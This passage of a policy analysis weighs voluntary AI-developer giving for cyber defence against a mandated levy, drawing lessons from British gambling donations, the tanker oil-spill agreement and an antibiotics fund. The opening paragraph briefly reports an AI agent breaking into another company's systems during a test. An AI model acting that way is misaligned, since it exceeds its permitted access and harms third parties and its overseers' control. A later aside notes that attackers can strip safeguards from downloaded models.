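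OpenAI made its $1 billion pledge when it was under pressure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) noted that the company had faced more scrutiny since July, when one of its AI agents, during a test, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models. Hackers had also attacked water systems that month. But the pledge, the scrutiny and the launch of Astra came so close together that the timing does not show whether OpenAI wanted to avoid regulation, sell Astra or respond to a real concern about the attacks.

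The 2024 election promises are better evidence that public pressure influences when companies give. Developers made them while voters and politicians were worried about deepfakes, and let them lapse when attention shifted.

Anthropic is a partial exception, because making a political donation to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards would be an odd way to prevent regulation in general. Anthropic may have wanted rules that would cost its rivals more, or it may have sincerely believed that the rules were necessary.

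Developers' interest in selling related products best explains the size and form of their giving, and outside pressure helps to explain its timing. If that is right, defenders can expect plenty of model credits soon after an alarming event, but less cash for technicians in a year without one. The end of OpenAI's six-month pledge will be a useful test. Offering the utilities only paid contracts would suggest that the company mainly wanted customers, while also helping those that cannot pay would suggest that it mainly wanted to protect them.

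### Matching gifts

If a government matches a developer's giving dollar for dollar, the developer pays only 50 cents for each dollar of defence. In the worked example, matching raises total spending from $100 million to $400 million and doubles the developers' own payments to $200 million.

Developers could also match each other's donations. If each of the four promised to match every dollar another gave, one developer's dollar would buy $4 of defence. Total spending would reach $1.6 billion, the amount they would choose if they decided together.

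Real donors respond much less than this. Andreoni and Payne describe an experiment in which an American nonprofit sent fundraising letters to about 50,000 people. Offering a match raised the share who gave from 1.8% to 2.2% and the average donation per letter by 19%. A three-for-one match brought in no more from donors than a one-for-one match. If developers responded the same way to a larger match, most of the extra money would come from the matching government.

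A German experiment suggests that a charity can raise more from other donors by announcing a large gift than by using it to match their donations. An opera house wrote to 14,000 customers to raise money for disadvantaged families. When it announced that a donor had already given €60,000, the average gift rose from about €74 to €132. When it used the same €60,000 to match gifts one for one, donors gave an average of about €92 of their own money.

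A company may be more sensitive to price than an opera-goer, so these results are only a rough guide. Two limits on matching apply to companies as well. Most matching offers have a cap, and gifts beyond it are not matched. And if the matching donor intends to pay the full amount whatever happens, the offer is really an ordinary gift.

Matching works badly with credits. If a government matched them at list price, a developer that spent 30 cents to serve a dollar of credits would attract a full dollar of public money. Matching only cash, or credits at their cost to the developer, would avoid this.

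### Pledges that depend on others joining

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others join. It removes the risk of paying for a project that then fails for lack of money.

Suppose a shared centre for repairing software costs $240 million, is useless if only half built, and is worth $100 million to each of four developers. None would build it alone, but each could pledge $60 million on condition that all four sign. Signing is then in each developer's interest, because each gains $40 million if all four sign. If any developer refuses, the centre isn't built and nobody gains.

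Projects with large fixed costs are the best candidates for a large early gift. Andreoni and Payne explain that such a project can either reach its goal or receive nothing, because nobody wants to pay for half of it. A large early gift can keep it from receiving nothing. In one laboratory test, when fixed costs were high, groups in which one person gave first raised more and were more likely to reach the goal.

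If such a contract needs only four signatures but a fifth developer also benefits from the centre, each company would rather be the one that doesn't sign, since it would gain $100 million instead of $40 million. Requiring all five to sign solves that problem but lets any one of them block the project.

The threat to cancel must also be believable. Suppose one of the four developers that could jointly fund $1.6 billion refuses to sign. If the other three cancelled, all four would go back to deciding alone and gain $175 million each. But the three would do better to go ahead without the fourth, spending $900 million in total and gaining $300 million each. The developer that refused would then gain $600 million without spending anything, compared with $400 million if it had signed. A developer that expects the others to carry on therefore has a good reason to refuse.

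Paying in instalments can reduce the risk, because each donor can check that the others have paid before it pays again. Andreoni and Payne report that groups in the laboratory gave more when they could contribute a little at a time. If each of the four developers paid its yearly contribution of $400 million in equal quarterly instalments, a developer that saw a rival miss the first payment could stop after losing $100 million.

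## What happened when other industries were asked to pay voluntarily?

British gambling companies, the world's tanker owners and a group of drug makers have each run a voluntary scheme to pay for problems connected with their business. The gambling companies gave at most £58 million a year. A compulsory levy then replaced their donations and raised about twice as much. The tanker owners did much better, bringing almost the whole industry into a binding agreement that ran for 27 years until international law replaced it. The drug makers promised about $1 billion for new antibiotics in 2020, but said that governments would also have to change how they pay for such drugs.

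### Gambling donations in Britain

Until April 2025, a company that wanted to keep its British gambling licence had to give something each year towards research, prevention or treatment of gambling harm, but it could choose how much. The regulator, the Gambling Commission, had no legal power to set an amount, according to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024). AI developers have no similar duty to give.

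Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that paid for treatment and prevention. In a report on its legacy, GambleAware (2026) traced its origins to a 2002 industry-funded trust that relied on ad hoc gifts. The charity later asked everyone who profited from British gambling to give at least 0.1% of their gross gambling yield, which is the stakes a company takes minus the winnings it pays out. A company with a yield of £50 million would have been asked for at least £50,000. The target for the whole industry was £10 million a year.

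The industry missed that target for years. GambleAware raised a record £8 million in 2016–17, still 20% short of the target (Racing Post, *GambleAware calls for statutory levy on betting operators*). After a year in which GambleAware received £9.6 million, five of the largest companies promised to raise their rate from 0.1% to 1% and their contributions to £60 million (Big Issue, *Gambling firms to pay £60m to help addicts after missing target*). The missed targets had already led to calls for a compulsory levy (Racing Post, *Donations to GambleAware surpass £10 million for first time*), so the timing fits the theory that companies give to forestall regulation.

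The next table combines GambleAware's totals, which include pledges, with yearly sums of the quarterly figures in the Gambling Commission's *List of organisations to which operators may direct their annual financial contribution* (2021). The Commission's figures cover every body it had approved to receive donations. GambleAware's figure for the final year also comes from this list.

| Year | Donations to GambleAware | Donations to all approved bodies | Levy |
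|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | £8 million | No comparable figure | None |
| 2019–20 | £10.05 million | No comparable figure | None |
| 2020–21 | £19.1 million | £25.6 million | None |
| 2021–22 | £34.7 million | £39.7 million | None |
| 2022–23 | £46.5 million | £53.6 million | None |
| 2023–24 | £49.5 million | £58.0 million | None |
| 2024–25 | £24.3 million | £36.4 million | None |
| 2025–26 | Scheme ended | Scheme ended | Just under £120 million |

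The largest gambling companies mostly kept their promise. Their trade body counted £122.5 million in donations over four years, against a pledge of £100 million, according to SBC News' *BGC reports record £122.5m funding increase* (2024). The industry had reason to publicise a high figure, but the charities' receipts also grew in the same period.

Few others followed. The four largest companies gave 92% of GambleAware's donations in 2022–23 and 94% the next year. All other donors gave about £3.6 million in 2022–23. UK Fundraising's *GambleAware received donations & pledges totalling £10.6m in first half* reported that individual gifts ranged from £7 to £4 million in the first half of 2021–22. A £7 gift would be 0.1% of a £7,000 yield, so it may have come from a tiny business, or from a larger one that wanted to meet its licence condition as cheaply as possible.

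The money also arrived unevenly. The approved bodies together received £0.7 million between July and September 2022, and £36.5 million between January and March 2023. A treatment clinic has to pay its staff every month, so it could depend on these gifts only if somebody held large reserves.

### The levy

The government said that many companies were not paying their fair share, that people thought the industry had too much influence over where the money went, and that this had damaged trust in the services. The trade body has answered such criticism by saying that its members had no say in the spending. GambleAware had campaigned for a compulsory levy since at least 2017, which suggests that its donors did not control it. But sceptics are still likely to doubt its independence, because it gets more than nine-tenths of its donations from four companies.

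The Gambling Act 2005 gave ministers the power to impose a levy, but Britain relied on donations for 20 years before they used it. The rates below come from the government's guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, and apply to the previous year's gross gambling yield unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Licensed business | Levy rate |
|---|---|
| Online operators and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Land-based casinos and betting | 0.5% |
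| Land-based bingo, adult gaming centres and on-course bookmakers | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and technical licences for machines | 0.1% |
| Society and local authority lotteries | 0.1% of what they keep after prizes and good causes |

The department chose different rates because some kinds of gambling have a stronger link to harm and some businesses have higher fixed costs. When the department consulted on the method, 60% of public health and treatment providers agreed with it, but only 24% of industry respondents did.

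The rate for a large online operator that already gave 1% rose only to 1.1%, and the operator would pay 0.5% on its betting shops. Most of the extra money therefore probably came from companies that had given much less. A £7 donation is no longer enough for them to keep their licences, because the regulator will revoke the licence of a company that does not pay its bill, according to Harris Hagan's *Gambling Commission publishes statutory levy guidance*. Companies that owe less than £10 pay nothing.

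The government wanted £90–100 million a year. The rates it first proposed would have raised about £84 million, so it increased them, and the first year brought in just under £120 million. According to the uncorrected transcript of the Liaison Committee's *Social and economic impact of the gambling industry follow-up* (2026), the gambling minister, Baroness Twycross, said this was more than double the voluntary funding. It was more than double the amount raised in even the best voluntary year.

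The levy's £120 million was a gain of only about £62 million over the £58.0 million given in 2023–24, because the voluntary system ended when the levy began. GambleAware said it would return any payment from a licensed operator unless the company confirmed in writing that the money was unrelated to the levy.

Donations had also dropped before the levy started. In November 2024 the government asked companies to keep giving at their current level, but the approved bodies received £9.4 million in January–March 2025, down from £29.0 million a year earlier. Companies may have held back because they knew they would soon have to pay the levy. But the largest companies' four-year pledge had run out in March 2024, so the levy may not explain the whole fall.

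### What happened to services during the change

Public bodies now decide how to spend the money. Half goes to treatment through NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments, 30% goes to prevention, and 20% goes to research. Operators had until October 2025 to pay the first bills, and the new treatment and prevention system did not start until April 2026.

GambleAware decided to close by March 31, 2026. In its last year it spent £8.3 million to keep services stable while the new funders made their decisions, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026). Hargrave warned that nobody would lead the new system and feared that providers with separate patient records might miss people at risk of suicide. GambleAware knew the existing services very well, but it was not a neutral judge of the system that replaced it because, as SBC News (2026)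 pointed out, it had hoped to keep its role in choosing services.

Gamban, which makes software that blocks gambling sites, lost its funding because it was a limited company, and began charging users in England and Scotland. About seven months later, in November 2026, the health department added it to the prevention fund for England. Six other groups joined at the same time, bringing the total to 40, according to *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026).

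Charities that failed to get levy money could apply for three months of support from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Gambling Levy Transition Fund*. To qualify, they had to have provided services under the old system in March 2026. Focus Gaming News' *Grants launched to help UK charities* reported a complaint that some charities had to consider whether they could carry on.

The government is abolishing NHS England, and local NHS boards will take over the funding of gambling treatment in April 2027, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026). GamCare, which runs the national helpline and has won £4 million from the prevention fund, told SBC News (2026) that people needed continuous access to support during the change.

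It is too early to know whether the levy has reduced harm. In the regulator's survey for 2024, before the levy began, 2.7% of adults had a score that suggests serious gambling problems, about the same as the year before.

### Oil tankers

In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off south-west England and spilled its cargo of crude oil. In response, tanker owners wrote the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution (TOVALOP). The owners set up a body called ITOPF to run it, according to ITOPF's *Our History*. Technology companies later started the Core Infrastructure Initiative in a similar response to the Heartbleed flaw.

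A tanker owner that joined TOVALOP promised either to clean up oil spilled by its ship or to compensate governments that did so. Governments' claims depended on the owner being at fault, but the agreement reversed the burden of proof, as a British minister explained in Hansard (1975), so the owner had to prove that it had not been careless. This made it much easier to settle a claim without going to court.

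The agreement took full effect in October 1969, once the owners of half the world's tanker tonnage had joined, according to ITOPF's anniversary brochure. Six months later it covered 80%. By 1977 members owned 98% of the tanker fleet outside the communist countries, plus some ships inside them, according to *TOVALOP/CRISTAL. where we are and where we are going* (1977), an ITOPF conference paper. The 50% threshold worked like an assurance contract, because the first owners to sign did not have to support the scheme alone. Oil companies also commonly required membership when they hired a tanker, so an owner that stayed out could lose business.

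In 1971 the oil companies added a second layer of compensation, a contract called CRISTAL, under which cargo owners paid when a spill cost more than the tanker owner's share under TOVALOP. TOVALOP initially paid at most $10 million for a spill, and CRISTAL brought the total to as much as $30 million. By the late 1980s TOVALOP's limit had risen to $70 million and the combined limit to $135 million.

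These limits covered most spills but not the worst ones. Exxon spent about $2 billion cleaning up the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, about 15 times the higher limit. A voluntary scheme that caps each member's payment can attract nearly everyone partly because someone else has to cover the largest losses.

The industry ran both schemes itself. Under CRISTAL (the *Contract Regarding A Supplement To Tanker Liability For Oil Pollution*), members owed obligations only to each other and to the company that administered the contract. Communities harmed by a spill, such as fishing villages, were not parties to it. The last version covered spills over the three years up to February 1997, so members were bound only until that term ended.

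Governments had been working on a compulsory system from the beginning. They adopted an international convention on tanker owners' liability in November 1969, less than two months after TOVALOP took effect, and later adopted a second one that created a compensation fund. The industry intended its own schemes to fill the gap until enough countries had ratified these treaties. By 1977 the first convention had replaced TOVALOP in 32 countries.

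A new version of the liability convention with considerably higher limits came into force in May 1996, according to The Swedish Club's *Rule 33 Membership of ITOPF*. The insurer UK P&I Club (1996) told its members that the boards running the voluntary schemes had decided not to renew them, and both schemes ended on February 20, 1997. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hole appears in tanker spill cover* (1997) quoted a warning from the firm Sedgwick that nobody was sure what would happen next. Victims then had to rely on the conventions, which did not help those in countries that had not joined.

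TOVALOP is the best evidence that an industry can organise nearly universal payment without a legal requirement. It is weaker evidence that such a scheme can last without one, because tanker owners always expected a law and many already faced one in some of the countries they sailed to.

### Antibiotics

Doctors try to keep new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria do not become resistant to them. This protects patients but leaves the maker with few sales. Achaogen, an American company, won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

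In July 2020 more than 20 drug companies launched the AMR (antimicrobial resistance) Action Fund with commitments of about $1 billion. Pfizer, Merck and Eli Lilly promised $100 million each. The companies hoped to bring two to four new antibiotics to patients by 2030.

The Fund buys stakes in small companies that are testing new treatments, so unlike a charity, it can make a profit if they succeed. Its first two investments, in 2022, were in Adaptive Phage Therapeutics and Venatorx, and it later backed others, including BioVersys and Vedanta Biosciences. There seems to be no complete public account of how much of the $1 billion it has invested. Altss' *AMR Action Fund*, an investor directory entry, lists the Fund's assets as undisclosed.

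Most drug companies did not contribute, although many benefit from effective antibiotics. Patients who have surgery or chemotherapy often need antibiotics to prevent or treat infections, so a company that sells only cancer drugs and does not contribute is a free rider.

The Fund's backers asked governments for reform because paying for trials does not create a buyer for the drug. After approval, a company still has to manufacture the drug and monitor its safety every year, even if doctors hardly use it. In 2022 the health service in England began paying a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, regardless of how much patients needed. The PASTEUR Act, which members of the US Congress first proposed in 2020, would create similar contracts. A 2016 review for the British government had recommended a reward of about $1 billion for each valuable new antibiotic, so the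 entire Fund would have covered only one such reward.

### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

| Feature | Gambling | Tankers | Antibiotics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main payers | Four companies | Nearly all tanker owners, and oil companies | More than 20 drug companies | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Link between one company and the harm | Sometimes visible in a customer's account | Usually clear from the ship | Rarely clear | Rarely clear |
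| Form of payment | Cash | Clean-up work and cash | Investment | Mostly the donor's own product |
| Years of voluntary payment | 2002–2025 | 1969–1997 | Since 2020 | Since 2023 |

AI giving is even more concentrated than gambling donations were, since most of it comes from OpenAI. Having few large companies makes it easier to reach an agreement, but it also lets one company withdraw most of the money. The gambling companies' pledge lasted four years, compared with six months for OpenAI's.

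TOVALOP, the tanker agreement, worked partly because everyone could see which ship had spilled the oil. After a cyberattack, investigators may not know whether the attacker used AI, let alone whose model it was. If the attacker ran a downloaded model on a private computer, no developer would have a record of it. TOVALOP would therefore be very hard to copy in a scheme that compensates victims of AI-assisted attacks. The gambling levy avoids this problem by charging a share of revenue, so nobody has to trace a person's losses to a particular company.

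One burden on defenders is easy to trace, though. A developer knows when its model finds a flaw in open-source software, and can count the reports it sends. Developers could agree to pay for the repairs that follow, much as tanker owners agreed to clean up spills from their own ships. At 40 hours of work each and $100 an hour, repairing the 4,458 flaws still outstanding in Anthropic's November count would cost up to about $18 million. Unlike the spills, which the tankers caused, the flaws were there before the model found them, so developers would be paying for the extra work and not for damage.

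Voluntary giving can start sooner than a levy. Britain took three years to go from planning a gambling levy to opening the first services under the new system, while Anthropic expected rivals to match its best cyber model within a year. OpenAI offered help soon after the July water attacks, when a new levy could not have funded any so quickly. But the British experience suggests that donations can fall while people wait for a levy, and that services need money set aside to cover the gap.

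The clearest difference is that gambling charities received cash they could spend on counsellors, while AI developers have mostly promised the use of their own models. Support in kind can still be valuable when it includes skilled people. ITOPF's specialists advised on oil spills throughout the life of TOVALOP, and tanker owners kept the organisation going after the agreement ended. The engineers whom developers must lend to Akrites resemble those specialists more than model credits do.

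Credits are more like the antibiotic fund. Both may later bring the giver profits, and both pay for one stage of the work while leaving someone else with a continuing cost. The fund can help a company finish its trials but does not buy the drug every year, and credits do not pay a water utility's technician.

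## Could voluntary giving replace a mandated contribution?

On its present record, voluntary giving could not replace a mandated contribution. The largest pledge is due to run out by March 2027, some of the biggest developers have announced little or nothing for outside defence, and outsiders cannot check who has received the model credits. But no current law or bill in the United States, the European Union or Britain seems to require frontier developers to pay for outside defence.

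### Five conditions

Gifts can replace a mandate only if they are large enough, last as long as the need does, come from the developers that matter, reach the defenders in greatest need, and are open to outside checking. Gifts that don't meet any one of these conditions may still be worth having alongside a mandate.

It is fairer to compare gifts with what a levy would raise than with the whole need, which a levy might not cover either. A levy of $10 million a year on each of five developers would raise $50 million a year, more than three times the cash that developers promised open-source foundations in 2026. Giving does better on support in kind, since nobody seems to have proposed a levy that would raise $1 billion for outside defence. Voluntary giving therefore probably provides too little cash, but it may provide enough access to models for now.

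Voluntary gifts do not last long enough to replace a mandated contribution. A water utility that hires a technician needs to know who will pay the salary in the third year, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced a successor to its six-month pledge. Its half-price offer to governments lasts longer, but a town would still have to pay the other half.

"The developers that matter" could mean those with the most money or those whose models create the most work for defenders. Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, have plenty of money, but neither has made a gift of known value since 2023. Chinese companies that release capable models for anyone to download also add to defenders' work, and none appears among the donors.

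Voluntary giving has a mixed record of meeting need. OpenAI rightly gives priority to organisations with few resources, but subsidised access to a model does not pay for staff or equipment.

Voluntary giving fails most clearly on verification. Help Net Security noted that OpenAI has not said how many defenders are in the first group of its pilot with MS-ISAC, the threat-warning centre for state and local government bodies. Until OpenAI publishes what it has awarded and how the awards are used, nobody outside the company can tell whether its pledge is large enough or reaches the poorest utilities.

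### What the law requires

The nearest thing to a mandated contribution is one section of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The section would require large frontier developers to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to any model that the federal cyber agency, CISA, judges to have cyber or software engineering abilities, whether or not the model is on public sale. Developers could impose "reasonable controls", and the section sets no price, so a developer might be able to comply while charging its normal rates.

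The same section would let CISA give maintainers cash grants for patching, maintenance and audits. The text doesn't require the agency to award these grants, although Cybersecurity Dive reported that it does, and it doesn't specify an amount. The money would come from the government, not from AI developers.

To qualify, maintainers would have to show that they need help and have the capacity to use it, which could exclude some of the most overworked volunteers. They would also have to be based in the United States, so Daniel Stenberg, who lives in Sweden, could not apply for help with curl, even though American companies use it widely.

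| Condition | Voluntary giving in 2026 | Open-source section of the House draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large enough | Little cash, many credits, unknown use | No sum for grants and no price for access |
| Lasts | Largest pledge ends by March 2027 | Expires after three years unless Congress renews it |
| Covers the developers that matter | Mostly OpenAI and Anthropic | All large developers with models that CISA judges capable |
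| Reaches the greatest need | Poor defenders have priority, but most help is AI | US maintainers only, so no help for water utilities |
| Open to checking | No figures for use of the credits | Reports from grant recipients, but no stated duty on developers to report |

The draft would therefore beat voluntary giving clearly only on coverage.

It also contains a compulsory payment for a different purpose. The House's summary, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, describes a power to charge large developers fees to help run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. Congress would also authorise $100 million a year for the center. The draft's sponsors were evidently willing to charge developers for their own regulation, but did not propose charging them for wider societal defence.

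The main bill no longer includes the open-source section. In July, Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which took up only one part of the earlier draft, according to the *Washington Examiner* article *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors each year. Developers would have to pay the auditors, but the audits would examine the developers' own conduct.

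By December there were three serious bills: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a regulator, model testing and powers to block dangerous models, but mentions no payment for outside defence. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Liability could compensate a utility after an attack and might make developers more careful, but it would not pay to secure the utility beforehand.

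State and European rules follow a similar pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks, report serious incidents and secure the models themselves. In Britain, according to the UK Government, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, asked leading AI companies to help build systems that find and fix flaws in critical networks, but companies may decline.

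An American state could try its own levy. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports, but it does not list payments for defence. The June draft was broader, with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A developer might argue that a levy was such a law. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

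### Who is asking for what

Hardly anyone argues openly that gifts make a mandate unnecessary. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* presents the voluntary commitments that developers made at the White House as building blocks for federal rules. But it also implies that developers cannot do the whole job, because it says the government has abilities no private company can match, including classified intelligence and expertise in cyber and biological defence.

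In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed a framework that OpenAI had presented to policymakers. It found that OpenAI had specified the limits on state law far more fully than the measurement methods and assessors the system would depend on. Most of the work on those methods and assessors would fall to the government.

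Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports that OpenAI has suggested funding social programmes through higher taxes on capital gains or corporate income, or through new taxes related to automated labour. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed that AI companies contribute to a federal fund for workers, without saying how much they would pay or whether the contribution would be a tax. Both proposals address lost jobs and leave out cyber defence.

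Defenders' associations have mostly asked for public funding. State and local governments want Congress to renew their cyber grants, and none of their associations seems to have called for a levy on developers. Renewing an existing programme is probably easier than creating a tax. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that the executive branch work with companies to decide which flaws matter most and patch them, ideally within months. That would need a lot of cooperation from developers, which could be voluntary.

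### The case for relying on gifts

Speed is the best argument for gifts, because a utility with an exposed controller cannot wait for a law to pass and take effect. OpenAI announced its $1 billion a week after the open letter that called for more support. Congress had not passed the House draft six months after it appeared. If it did pass, CISA would have 90 days to write the rules and 180 days to start telling maintainers that the programme existed.

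This is a strong reason to accept gifts now. It is a weaker reason to rely on them later, because once a levy had built up a reserve, the fund could pay for emergency help within days, as an insurer does.

Developers can also offer things that tax revenue cannot buy. When Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview, the model was not on general sale, so a government fund with $100 million could not have bought access for a hospital. Developers can also send engineers who know how their models fail.

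A law could demand access, however, as the House draft does. It would struggle to compel good judgement about who should have that access. A developer that has to admit every eligible maintainer will admit more people whose accounts an attacker might steal. The draft's "reasonable controls" are meant to deal with this, but a reluctant developer could also use them to keep maintainers out.

Gifts also do not depend on public budgets, so a company can support a body such as MS-ISAC after the government has cut its funding. But internal politics affect corporate budgets too, and a gift tied to a product launch may end when the company's priorities change.

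Finally, a levy could displace gifts. Suppose defenders use half of the in-kind support that developers pledged in 2026 and value it at 40 cents on the dollar. That support is worth about $229 million to them, and the year's cash gifts to open-source foundations bring the total to about $245 million. If a levy raised $200 million a year and developers cancelled everything in response, defenders would be about $45 million worse off in the first year. By the end of the second year, the levy would have provided much more than the cancelled gifts, unless developers would otherwise have renewed their pledges. Developers would probably keep giving something, because credits bring them customers.

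### The case for a mandate

A legally required yearly payment would let a foundation hire permanent engineers instead of buying another round of audits. It would also reach companies that give nothing. When a developer spends $10 million on open-source repairs, its rivals benefit without paying. Requiring every large developer to pay would remove that competitive disadvantage.

The other advantage is that a public body could start from what a defender lacks, whereas developers naturally offer their own products. A public body could buy a village a new controller, pay for a shared technician, or decide that a particular hospital needs no AI.

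Supporters of voluntary giving can answer that governments do not always spend according to need or on time. The House draft would help open-source maintainers but not water utilities. The earlier federal cyber grants were slow to reach local projects.

Congress might also use money from a levy to replace federal spending. If a levy raised $300 million for local cyber defence and Congress then stopped considering the $300 million in grants that state and local associations want, defenders would gain nothing from the levy. The law could require the government to keep its own spending at a set level, although a later Congress could repeal that rule.

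I find the case for a mandate stronger for salaries and equipment,

 and the case for gifts stronger for emergencies and for access to restricted models. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly talking about different kinds of help.

### Hard cases

#### Models that anyone can download

A company that releases its model for download has already given defenders something useful. A hospital can run the model on its own computers, and the developer cannot raise the price or withdraw access. Attackers can also download the model and remove its safeguards.

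A duty to provide access would add almost nothing here, since maintainers can already download the model. They would still need computers to run it, so a useful contribution would have to be cash or computing time. Some of these developers may also be too small for a mandate to cover. The July FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large only if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

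#### Foreign developers

The same bill covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which is broad enough to include foreign companies that do business with Americans. Collecting the money is harder, because a Chinese company with no American office or customers could ignore the bill even if thousands of Americans downloaded its model.

Voluntary giving does not solve this problem either, so the problem is a weak reason to prefer gifts to a mandate. Britain and the EU face a milder version because, although most frontier developers are based elsewhere, those companies want to keep selling there and so have a reason to pay.

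#### A donor in financial trouble

Most of the announced support depends on OpenAI's finances. A company that needs to save money can cut gifts more easily than salaries or computing contracts.

If a developer fails, a foundation keeps the cash it has already received, but unused credits may be worthless because they depend on the developer continuing to run the model. A levy would also bring in less if a large developer failed, but the other companies would still have to pay.

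#### Agreements between competitors

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which could make developers cautious about joint pledges. Paying into an independent fund together, as five developers did in March, carries little obvious risk. An agreement that every developer would offer utilities a discount of exactly 50% would look much more like price-fixing.

One law lets companies share cybersecurity information without antitrust concerns, and the House draft would extend it until 2035. The law might not protect a joint pledge, because agreeing how much each company will give is different from sharing information about a flaw. A mandate avoids this problem because the government sets the payment, so the companies don't need to agree on one.

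### Mixed designs

A law could also keep the useful parts of voluntary giving and repair the conditions it fails.

| Design | Condition it repairs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Levy that credits verified gifts | Coverage and duration, and size if the levy is large | Companies may still choose recipients that suit their products |
| Public matching | Size, and need if only some gifts qualify | Depends on public budgets and willing donors |
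| Compulsory disclosure | Checking | Does not require anyone to give |
| Pledges made binding by contract | Duration | Does not bind companies that refuse to sign |
| Compulsory access with public grants | Coverage, for access to models | Taxpayers provide the cash |

Under a levy that credits gifts, each developer owes a fixed amount and subtracts what it has verifiably given. A company that already gives enough pays nothing more, so it has no reason to cancel its gifts, while a company that gives nothing pays the full amount in cash.

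The design fails if the law counts credits at list price. Suppose a developer owes $10 million and gives $10 million in credits, which cost it $3 million to serve and which defenders value at $4 million. Compared with a cash payment, the developer saves $7 million and defenders lose $6 million. If the law instead counted only credits that defenders had used, and valued them at the cost of serving them, the developer would still owe $7 million. The law could also count only gifts to defenders on a public list, which would direct help to where it is needed.

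Matching can direct money in a similar way. A government could match cash for technicians and equipment but not credits, so a $5 million gift for shared technicians would become $10 million. This would make the most neglected kind of help cheaper to give. It would also bring back the budget politics that gifts avoid, because the government would have to fund its half every year.

Compulsory disclosure would be the easiest option to add to existing bills. The July FRONTIER Act requires developers to publish a report with each new model and forbids them from knowingly making inaccurate statements on the subjects the report must cover. Congress could add giving for outside defence to those subjects, or require a separate yearly statement, since gifts do not follow the timing of model releases. The auditors whom large developers must hire could check the figures. The law should define the measures,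 because companies that chose their own under the 2024 election accord produced reports that nobody could compare.

A developer could voluntarily sign a contract that binds it to keep paying, which could give the recipient a steady income. For example, it might promise the Center for Internet Security $20 million a year for five years, agree to give a year's notice before any change, and have a third party hold the next payment. The recipient should be a party to the contract so that it can sue if the money does not arrive.

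Developers could adopt contracts and disclosure immediately, without a new tax. Neither would secure a contribution from a company that has decided not to give. To get one, a government would need to impose a levy or a legal duty to provide help.
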